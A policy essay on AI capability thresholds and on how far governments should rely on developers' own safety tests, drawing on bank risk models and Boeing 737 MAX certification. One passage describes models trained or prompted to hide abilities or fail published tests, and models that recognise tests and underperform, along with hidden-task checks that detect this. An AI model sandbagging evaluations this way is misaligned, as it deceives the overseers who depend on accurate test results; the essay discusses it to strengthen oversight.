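On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

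To calculate perplexity, a tester gives a model a passage and records the probability that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The formula is:

Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here, p is the probability the model assigns to each correct token. A model that gave the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. Because lower scores mean better prediction, a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity, and models scoring below it would need stronger safeguards.

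This measure has some advantages. A tester can calculate it easily and exactly, without judging whether a laboratory protocol is feasible or a network is well defended. It also tends to fall steadily as developers train larger models on more text, so a company could predict roughly when its models would reach a limit.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also thought companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks well, usually after it has learned to predict text.

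His last objection is that a perplexity limit could favour some developers over others. Reinforcement learning, better tools and more time to reason can each make a model much better at writing software or attacking networks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that gets most of its progress from these methods could keep improving its models under the limit, while a company that relies on larger initial training would reach it sooner, even though its model might be less dangerous.

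Technical choices could also change the ranking. Developers split text into tokens in different ways, and a model that uses shorter tokens usually has a lower perplexity. For example, if two models assign the same overall probability to a passage, but one divides it into twice as many tokens, that model could score 4 and the other 16. Testers can correct for this by measuring prediction per character. They would still have to choose the text, and a company could deliberately worsen its score by making its model bad at predicting that kind of text.

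The criteria in legislation create similar advantages. The July FRONTIER Act would require an assessment by a verification organisation only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A company that had spent $15 billion on a powerful model but had few customers would not need one. The Under Secretary could raise these amounts but not lower them, so the government could not use this power to cover a smaller company that learned to build equally dangerous models for less money.

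CAISI would face the same problem if it used the SAFE AI Act to limit the growth of capabilities. It could instead limit computing power, which is easier to measure, but that would restrict the companies that need the most computing power more than those with efficient methods.

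## Earlier reliance on regulated firms: bank risk models and aircraft certification

Bank supervisors and aviation regulators let firms do much of their own testing long before AI developers wrote safety frameworks. Outsiders have since checked some of the results. Large German banks that set their capital requirements with their own models underestimated how often borrowers would default. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified a Boeing aircraft whose flight-control software depended on assumptions that proved wrong in two crashes.

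### How banks came to estimate their own risk

A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, tied required capital to risk in 1988. Its first rules sorted assets into a few broad classes, each with a fixed requirement. A bank could therefore earn more by lending to a riskier company in the same class without holding more capital.

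Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks either use a standard approach much like the old one or use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year. Banks on the advanced version of the own-models approach also estimated how much they would lose if the borrower defaulted. According to the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the committee wrote the formula that turned these estimates into a capital requirement. It aimed for a level of capital that a bank's losses would exceed in only about one year in a thousand.

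The authorities thus decided how much risk was tolerable, and the banks measured the risk. By contrast, governments that rely on AI developers' frameworks have mostly let the company decide how much risk is tolerable, while running some tests themselves.

German supervisors examined each bank model and delayed approval if they were not satisfied. The bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring credit risk. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year and adjust it if its estimates did not match actual defaults. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, so supervisors had a great deal to check.

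### How a lower estimate reduces required capital

The Basel II formula for a company loan can be written as:

Capital as a share of the loan = loss given default × (bad-year default rate − average default rate) × maturity adjustment

The bank estimates the average default rate, and the formula converts it into a rate for a very bad year. The bank subtracts the average rate because it should already have set money aside for ordinary losses. The maturity adjustment reflects the length of the loan.

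Suppose a bank lends a company €1 million for two and a half years. The bank estimates a 1% chance of default and would lose 45% of the loan if that happened. The formula converts the 1% into a default rate of about 14% in a bad year. With a maturity adjustment of about 1.26, the capital requirement is 0.45 × (0.14 − 0.01) × 1.26, or about 7.4% of the loan.

The table shows how the risk weight and the capital change if the bank lowers its estimate. The risk weights for the three estimates come from the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). The capital is 8% of the loan multiplied by the risk weight.

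| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Capital required for €1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 92.32% | €73,856 |
| 0.50% | 69.61% | €55,688 |
| 0.25% | 49.47% | €39,576 |
| Standard approach, company without a credit rating | 100% | €80,000 |

Lowering the estimate of a borrower's probability of default from 1% to 0.25% cuts the required capital by 46%, although the borrower is as risky as before. A given change in the estimate has the largest effect on required capital for the safest borrowers. Lowering an estimate from 0.10% to 0.05% cuts the requirement by a third, and a supervisor would struggle to prove the lower figure wrong, because the expected number of defaults among 1,000 such borrowers is one a year at the higher estimate and one every two years at the lower.

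### What the German loan data showed

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared banks' risk estimates with what borrowers later did. They used data for 2008 to 2012 from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample had opted for internal models, but they made about half of the loans.

Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard approach. It reported default estimates for both groups, but only the estimates for loans under its own models affected how much capital it had to hold.

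| | Loans under internal models | Loans still under the standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan records | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Actual default rate | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated defaults where a low estimate saved them capital, and slightly overestimated them where it did not. The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two banks in the same year, with one loan in each group. Estimates for the same company were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement. This is strong evidence that the rules affected the estimates, because both banks were supposed to be estimating the same company's risk of default.

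Banks also underestimated default rates most where they had the most to gain. In the quarter of model-based loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted an average default rate of 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%. In the quarter with the highest estimates, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the prediction. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks. Behn and colleagues roughly estimate that using actual default rates would have raised required capital for the unsecured part of the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

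The problem was mainly in new loans. The banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio switched to the new rules. Supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. By 2010, the shortfall in estimates was about one percentage point larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. One possible reason is that banks had less incentive to consider unfavourable information that was hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers.

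The banks still had real expertise. The approved models underestimated the overall default rate, but they ranked borrowers by risk of default more accurately than the unapproved models did.

The higher interest rates on model-based loans suggest that banks knew these loans were riskier than they had reported, but Behn and colleagues could work out interest rates for only a small part of the sample. Some of the gap between reported and actual risk may also be unintentional. A company may tend to borrow from whichever bank has the most optimistic view of it, so a bank's loans will include many whose risk its model underestimated.

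Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of outright fraud, and their results do not show that the banks had captured their supervisors. Honest supervisors could have missed the pattern because they assessed models one at a time, often with data on few defaults, and could not see the interest rates on individual loans. Behn and colleagues also doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted their behaviour to those models too.

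### The 72.5% floor and the case for internal models

The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) acknowledges that many people lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios during the financial crisis. The committee still let banks use internal models but limited how much capital the models could save them. Under Basel III's output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets (its assets multiplied by their risk weights) must be at least 72.5% of the figure under the standard approach, which limits the saving to 27.5%.

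If a bank held only loans like the one in the example, the floor would be 72.5% of €80,000, or €58,000 per loan. Reducing the estimate from 0.50% to 0.25% would save nothing, because both model results are below the floor. But reducing it from 1% to 0.50% would still save nearly €16,000. The floor limits the damage from a low estimate but does not correct the estimate. The floor also applies to the bank's total, so a bank could use very low estimates for some loans if its figures for others were high enough.

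Banks had a reasonable argument for using their own models. A flat requirement treats a safe company and a risky one alike, which discourages lending to the safe one, and banks know their borrowers better than supervisors do. BBVA Research (2017), part of the Spanish bank BBVA, called better comparability between banks a valid aim but warned that pursuing it could make capital requirements less sensitive to risk. That would disadvantage a bank whose loans are all very safe. The German results weaken the argument, though, because the loans under internal models had lower capital requirements and at least as many losses.

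The level of the floor depended on negotiation as well as evidence. Disagreement over it delayed the reforms by a year, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*. The European Union published its version in June 2024. Committee figures reported in *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* suggest that the floor will determine the requirements of about a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021.

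*Model-Based Capital Regulation*, a 2025 review by the economists behind the German study, points to the advantages of simpler rules such as leverage ratios. A leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its assets without estimating their risk. It is harder to manipulate but brings back the problem that safe and risky loans require the same capital.

### How Boeing's employees certified work for the FAA

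Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA must certify that the design meets its safety rules. The agency delegates much of this work to a unit of the manufacturer's own employees, who check designs and tests and can approve some of them on the FAA's behalf. The FAA writes the rules and issues the certificate, but the manufacturer pays many of the people who decide whether the design complies.

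The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing had given the plane larger engines, which changed how it handled, and had added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle between the plane and the oncoming air.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane more than 20 times before it crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines plane and killed 157 people. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the aircraft for its return to service, it listed the use of a single sensor and MCAS's repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

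Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command and correct it within about four seconds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS had also misfired on the Lion Air plane the day before it crashed. That crew regained control after a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them what to do. The crews of the two flights that crashed had no such help. The captain of the Lion Air flight that crashed had more than 5,100 hours on Boeing 737s, so inexperience is a poor explanation for that crash.

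Boeing was not solely responsible for the mistaken assumption about pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that official guidance on pilots' reaction times needed updating. In its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel's chair questioned whether certification took enough account of how surprise and several simultaneous alarms affect pilots. The FAA's rules for modified aircraft also focused on each change separately, which made it easier to miss how new software, old systems and pilots would interact.

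Boeing designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns and, during development, extended it to low speeds, where it became much more aggressive. AIN (2019) reported that the panel found the FAA was too little involved and knew too little about the system to assess Boeing's work properly. According to the Insurance Journal (2019), the panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who held FAA authority.

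In the House committee's report, Democratic staff attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. The international panel did not go that far, and took no position on whether delegation was desirable in general. An agency can miss a fatal flaw because it does not know how a system works, without favouring the manufacturer. But the pressure on Boeing's employees is a more direct sign of a conflict of interest than anything in the German bank study.

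### The 2020 reform and the case for delegation

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. Before delegating decisions about critical systems, the agency must check the underlying assumptions about how people will behave. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that can move important flight controls without a direct pilot command. These changes address the main failures in the MAX case without requiring the FAA to run every test itself.

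Supporters of delegation could point to a very good safety record. Over five years, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and the international panel credited the FAA's certification process with a major role in producing aircraft this safe. US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. This record shows that a system can rely heavily on manufacturers and still produce safe aircraft for a long time, but not how much of the safety was due to delegation, since better pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation presumably contributed too.

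The FAA also argued that it lacked the staff to do the work itself. Daniel Elwell, its acting administrator, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. This is a good argument against ending delegation altogether, but not against assigning more specialists to the newest and most dangerous parts of a design.

### What carries over to AI testing

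The banks' model-based loans included about 6,000 defaults, so Behn and colleagues could measure the banks' errors. Aviation investigators had wreckage, flight data and decades of accident records. AI testers have no such record for biological attacks. Cyberattacks are common, but it is often hard to tell how much a particular AI model contributed.

Banking and aviation also had established standards, and their regulators could refuse approval. A German supervisor could keep a bank on the standard approach, and the FAA could withhold a certificate or ground a fleet. Britain's AISI has no such powers over AI models, and the EU's AI Office does not approve models before release. If bank supervisors, with better data and stronger powers, missed a large error in the banks' figures, AI testers should not take a developer's results on trust.

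The bank study suggests starting with models that scored just below a threshold, where a slightly higher score would mean costly safeguards or a delay. A state tester could repeat the developer's own tests on these models and, over time, check whether its results differed from the company's more than they did for other models. There are too few leading models for this evidence to be as convincing as the German data, and Anthropic's precautions with Claude Opus 4 show that companies will not always behave as the banks did.

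A fallback like the banks' standard approach could also work for AI. A government could require strong safeguards for any model above a simple limit, such as an amount of computing power, until the developer showed that the model didn't need them. If a test was inconclusive, the safeguards would stay in place. The limit would cover some harmless models, much as the output floor makes some banks hold more capital than their loans require.

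The MAX case supports requiring AI developers to tell government testers when a system changes. A developer may retrain a model or give it new tools after a government test, and the earlier result may no longer apply. Standards written by governments can also become outdated. Some of the outdated assumptions in the MAX case were in official guidance that had served aviation for decades. AISI's cyber ranges became too easy within months, so government AI tests would need much more frequent review than that guidance did.

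## Letting firms set the test, or relying on expertise: the arguments

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count industry influence as regulatory capture only if it leads to a policy outcome against the public interest. By that definition, a government that adopts a company's test has not necessarily been captured, because the test may be the best one available. It is also not capture if officials write a bad threshold with no help from industry. Both sides therefore argue about what is likely to happen when governments borrow from companies, and most of their arguments apply to some parts of a test more than to others.

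### The case for relying on developers

Developers usually know best how their models behave and how to draw out their full ability, so a government that leaves them out will probably get worse tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists expertise and low cost as the advantages of having companies develop tests. Regulators in older fields have made a similar argument. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) quotes an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency who wanted companies involved early. Otherwise, he said, the agency would write ridiculous rules because "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

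This is a good argument for borrowing developers' methods, but not for borrowing everything in their safety frameworks. Developers know their models, but they have no special knowledge of terrorists or power grids. Anthropic needed government help to recognise dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons.

A second argument is that company frameworks can serve as prototypes for regulation. Companies try out a rule voluntarily and find out what fails, so legislators can avoid making an untested rule binding. METR expected regulators to learn from companies' experience.

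However, a company may have other reasons for wanting its prototype to become law. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new compliance costs while their competitors have to catch up. A company also writes its framework knowing that competitors might not follow it. Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause partly for this reason. A law would bind every developer in its market, so a legislature that copied the weaker commitment would be making a concession it had much less need for.

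Shared methods also make results comparable. Anterola and colleagues point out that one company's safety measures do less good if others don't adopt comparable protections. They propose a common minimum, which would still let any company set a stricter threshold for itself. If governments used the methods companies already use, they could start comparing models sooner.

But testers only need to use the same test to compare models, and a developer doesn't have to write it. AISI's 32-step network attack allowed people to compare Anthropic's Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although neither company had designed it. Testers who share a test also share its mistakes. If every tester used a biology test that left out the hardest stage of an attack, their results would agree but still be misleading.

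The last argument for reliance is that state testers are small and the science is young, so a government that tried to write everything itself might do all of it badly. In *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine evaluation systems from other industries and concluded that large jurisdictions such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees for AI evaluations, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. The EU's evaluation unit is far smaller.

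A staff shortage is a reason for an agency to borrow companies' tests for now, but an agency that only borrows will struggle to build its own expertise. Companies' knowledge is also limited because the science is new. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the assumptions behind any claim that a test shows a model is safe. The testers must have thought of every relevant threat and drawn out the model's full ability, and a model that fails the test task must also be unable to do the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so a government that uses a company's test also relies on the company's unproven assumptions.

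### How an interested author could weaken a test

A threshold determines when a company has to pay for safeguards or delay a product, so the company has a financial interest in a high threshold and a low estimate of how close its model is to reaching it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that limits on risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates, as happened when German banks' estimates affected their capital requirements. This can happen without lying, because setting a threshold involves many judgement calls and a small bias in each could add up.

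A disaster involving its model could ruin a company, so companies also have reason to be careful, as Anthropic was with Claude Opus 4. Government authors have interests too, so a threshold written by the state would not necessarily be neutral. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that industry can capture a central regulator without any corruption, and that lawyers, teachers, healthcare providers and other groups whose income AI threatens could also put pressure on it. But a regulator can face pressure in several directions, whereas the money a company saves by raising its threshold always favors a higher one.

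In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to the companies' financial interest and also think the public should deliberate about how much risk to accept from AI. They trace modern risk thresholds to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems, which established how much risk society would accept. Governments have not agreed on any such level for AI. The AI Now Institute, their employer, says that safety efforts led by industry technologists are weakening long-established protocols, particularly for military systems.

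The older limits are difficult to apply to general-purpose AI, though. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can work towards this figure because they can usually specify in advance how a component might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that this condition does not hold for the most advanced AI systems, which people use for many purposes in open-ended settings. An AI developer therefore could not credibly estimate whether its system met the aviation limit. This difficulty doesn't give companies any better claim to choose the new limits.

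Companies can also weaken a test by leaving a hazard out. The 22 experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought that many current risk estimates might only be lower bounds because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. A company's estimate could therefore be too low even if every number in it were right. A government that copied the hazards in Anthropic's scaling policy, for example, would not test for cyberattacks. But the list of hazards is the easiest part of a test for a government to write itself, as AISI did when it added fraud and effects on society, so the risk of omissions is a strong objection to copying a company's list but a weak one to using its methods.

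Finally, a company that knows the test can train its model for it. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research in which prompting and training, both ordinary tools for developers, made models hide particular abilities or hit chosen scores. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score suits the developer. Suppose a tester has 50 published cyber tasks and 50 hidden ones of equal difficulty, and a model solves 5 of the published tasks and 20 of the hidden ones. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, so the tester would have good reason to suspect that the model had learned to fail the published tasks.

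Hidden tasks work well against this kind of training, but not against a model that recognises tests in general, because such a model could underperform on both sets. They also have to stay hidden. If the tester runs them on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read them, and the tester may then need new tasks for the next model.

### Information capture and the first draft

Wagner, a law professor, studied how companies gain influence over technical rules in the United States. She defines "information capture" as the excessive use of information to gain control over a regulator's decisions. US agencies must consider everything people submit about a proposed rule, and they can be sued if they overlook something important. Companies can afford to send large amounts of technical detail. Groups with less money eventually stop trying to read all of it, and the agency hears mostly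 from industry. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone.

The stage before an agency publishes its proposal is the most directly relevant to safety frameworks. In a preliminary study of EPA rules on hazardous air pollutants, Wagner and her co-authors found that the agency had an average of 153 recorded contacts per rule with industry at this stage, 9 with state and local regulators, and 0.7 with public interest groups. Wagner also cites a corporate official who spent about nine months preparing 300 pages of draft regulation and supporting data, then gave them to the EPA before the agency had started its own work. He thought this had a tremendous impact. According to a guide for industry participants, the reasoning behind this tactic is that whatever the agency leaves in a company's draft reflects the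 company's thinking.

Safety frameworks gave AI developers a similar advantage. They were detailed and already in use when legislators began to write laws, so officials could start by editing them. But officials don't always adopt what developers wrote. The EU's Code of Practice kept harmful manipulation on its list of risks after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own. Frameworks are also public, so critics can challenge them, which they couldn't do with a draft that a company had sent privately to the EPA.

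Wei and colleagues looked for these kinds of influence in AI policy. In January and February 2024, they held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with experts from government, research and civil society. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most for AI. The table shows some of the results.

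| Route of influence | What companies do | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Promote their own framing, standards or measures | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or work with researchers who inform policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Use their reputation for expertise or success | 7 |
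| Media capture | Influence coverage through sponsorship and contacts | 7 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Wei and colleagues give Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of agenda-setting. A think-tank executive told them that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. But most of the experts did not believe that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly that capture could lead to weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

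These counts show which routes the experts considered important, not how much any route changed a policy. The sample was small and not random, and showing people a list may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place before most government tests of AI models. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a harsher verdict in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describing AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

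The interviews suggest that Wagner's theory fits AI only in part. Nine mentioned companies withholding or selecting information, while only one mentioned companies sending too much. An AI tester's usual problem is that it can't see enough of the model. But too little information could lead to the same dependence as too much. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek expertise from dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. Officials who know a model mainly through its developer's reports will probably ask about the risks in those reports and may not think of others. The former congressional staffer compared arguing with AI companies about technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

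Some recent evidence counts against a simple version of this theory. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the citations from 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

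This is good evidence that officials have other sources if they ask for comments. It doesn't show which evidence they used, and it leaves out private meetings before a proposal, when Wagner thinks industry has its best chance of influence. Public comments also can't replace access to an unreleased model.

### Proposals for dividing the work

Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways of developing a test.

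| Who develops it | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A state tester | Independence, security, access to classified information | High cost, little help to outside testers |
| A state tester with hired experts | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight, access to classified information | High cost, effort of coordination |
| Third parties with grants | Flexibility, several groups can repeat the work | Less quality control and public accountability |
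| The developer | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, less outside oversight |

They would choose between these separately for each test. They would first find out who could develop the test, given the expertise, model access, money and security clearances it requires, and then ask which of those developers would be fastest and which are independent enough. If a capable developer has a conflict of interest, they would also ask whether a public body could detect a bad test, and how long that would take.

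They recommend that the government develop the test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work may require classified information and deep access to the model. For studies of whether a model helps people use public knowledge about such weapons, they would fund several third parties and possibly require companies to develop tests too, provided that outsiders could verify the companies' tests. Anthropic's uplift trials would currently be a poor choice for a company test, since others can't replicate them.

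Using an outside tester doesn't always remove the conflict of interest, because a testing firm that relies on AI companies for repeat business has a reason to keep them happy. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a state tester could negotiate access and contracts on the firm's behalf.

Stein and colleagues divide the work according to how much of the model a tester can see. A black-box tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs, a white-box tester can examine its internal workings, and a grey-box test falls between the two. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially grey-box and white-box ones, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and companies' claims are expensive to verify. Private evaluators could do black-box tests and audits of governance and security under public oversight.

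Neither proposal settles how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to decide this, because the decision involves weighing harms against benefits, accounting for the cost of safeguards and choosing how to treat uncertainty. But they consider current risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for release decisions. They recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also recommend that regulators explore this approach.

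For example, a government might accept at most one additional successful attack on a water system every ten years, or 0.1 a year. If 50 groups a year attempted such an attack, with or without the model, the model could raise their success rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Testers would then have to work out which score on a practice system corresponded to that increase. If the estimate were five attempts a year instead of 50, the permitted increase would be 2 percentage points. A developer that supplied the estimate could therefore change the capability threshold substantially without changing the government's limit.

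Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop proposed that developers produce at least the baseline risk models, which outside evaluators could then validate, challenge or extend using independent information. An evaluator with police data, for example, might replace the five attempts with 50. Another point raised at the workshop was that an organisation should not both help a developer build a risk model and later audit it.

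This arrangement would use the developer's knowledge and make the company pay for the first version. However, evaluators who start with a company's model may find it easier to correct a number than to notice a missing scenario. They could reduce this danger by listing scenarios themselves before reading the company's list. Wagner similarly proposes that US agencies have an early period in which policy staff can develop ideas without pressure from interested groups.

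### Borrowing a test, a threshold or a decision rule

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish the authority to write an evaluation's tasks from the authority to set its rules, including what counts as harm and how to score the results. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by national AI safety institutes. In one 2025 joint test, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore and Britain led the exercise. Similarly, a state tester that writes its own tasks but compares the results with a company's threshold controls only part of the evaluation.

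The case for borrowing from developers is strongest for test methods. Developers know a lot about running tests, and other testers can often find a test's errors by repeating it with better tools or different tasks. A government tester can also run a company's test alongside its own and investigate if the results differ.

Thresholds differ from test methods because no experiment can show how much risk is tolerable. A developer can provide evidence about what happens at a given level of AI ability, but its technical expertise doesn't qualify it to decide whether the public should accept the result. If a government borrows a company's threshold because it has nothing better, it should at least estimate how much harm that threshold would allow.

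A decision rule determines who bears the risk when a test result is uncertain. If a company adds unnecessary safeguards, it bears most of the loss itself, but if it releases a dangerous model, most of the harm may fall on other people. A company would therefore be tempted by a rule that allows release unless a test proves danger, while the public might prefer one that requires safeguards until the company shows they are unnecessary. If the test is noisy, the two rules could lead to opposite decisions from the same data. A government tester that copies a company's decision rule therefore concedes more to the company than one that copies its test, even if the rule looks like a minor procedural detail.

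### When reliance is defensible

A government can meet many of these objections and still use developers' expertise. To do so, it first needs its own threat model, which officials should write before they study the company's in detail. The threat model can be short, but it should name the attackers and harms that worry the government, so that officials can see which ones the company's tests leave out. Security agencies can contribute information that companies lack.

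State testers should also keep some test items secret to protect the test from developers. They can still publish sample tasks and the scoring method, and show the secret items to trusted outside experts. Without outside review, the tester's mistakes would go undiscovered. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured similar tiered disclosure for risk models, with general findings for a wide audience and sensitive details for trusted technical bodies.

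If a law or a state tester adopts a company's text, it should name a dated version, so the company can't change the government's standard by revising its own policy. Officials should review that version on a fixed schedule, and sooner if a much more capable model appears.

If a government published its reasons for adopting a company's threshold or test, outsiders could judge whether it did so on merit or for convenience. Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and have independent experts review the justifications. They would halt development if the justifications were inadequate. Applied strictly, this could stop work on the most advanced models, because they see no way currently to justify some of the assumptions about models that act autonomously. A government that found this too drastic could still publish the list and explain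 which inadequately justified assumptions it had decided to accept. It should also explain its own choices, including why it adopted a company's threshold and what alternatives it considered.

The last condition is that officials can depart from what the company wrote by setting a stricter threshold, running a different test or rejecting the company's interpretation of a result. This takes resources as well as legal authority. In the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, groups that designed their own evaluations but did not control the computing power, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. A state tester with the right to write a new test but no staff or computers to run it would be in much the same position.

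Even a tester with enough resources may keep using a threshold written by a developer, because changing it takes effort and could lead to a dispute. A government could make each adoption expire after a year unless officials renewed it and published their reasons. Safeguards should remain in force while officials decide, so that a developer could not benefit from the delay.
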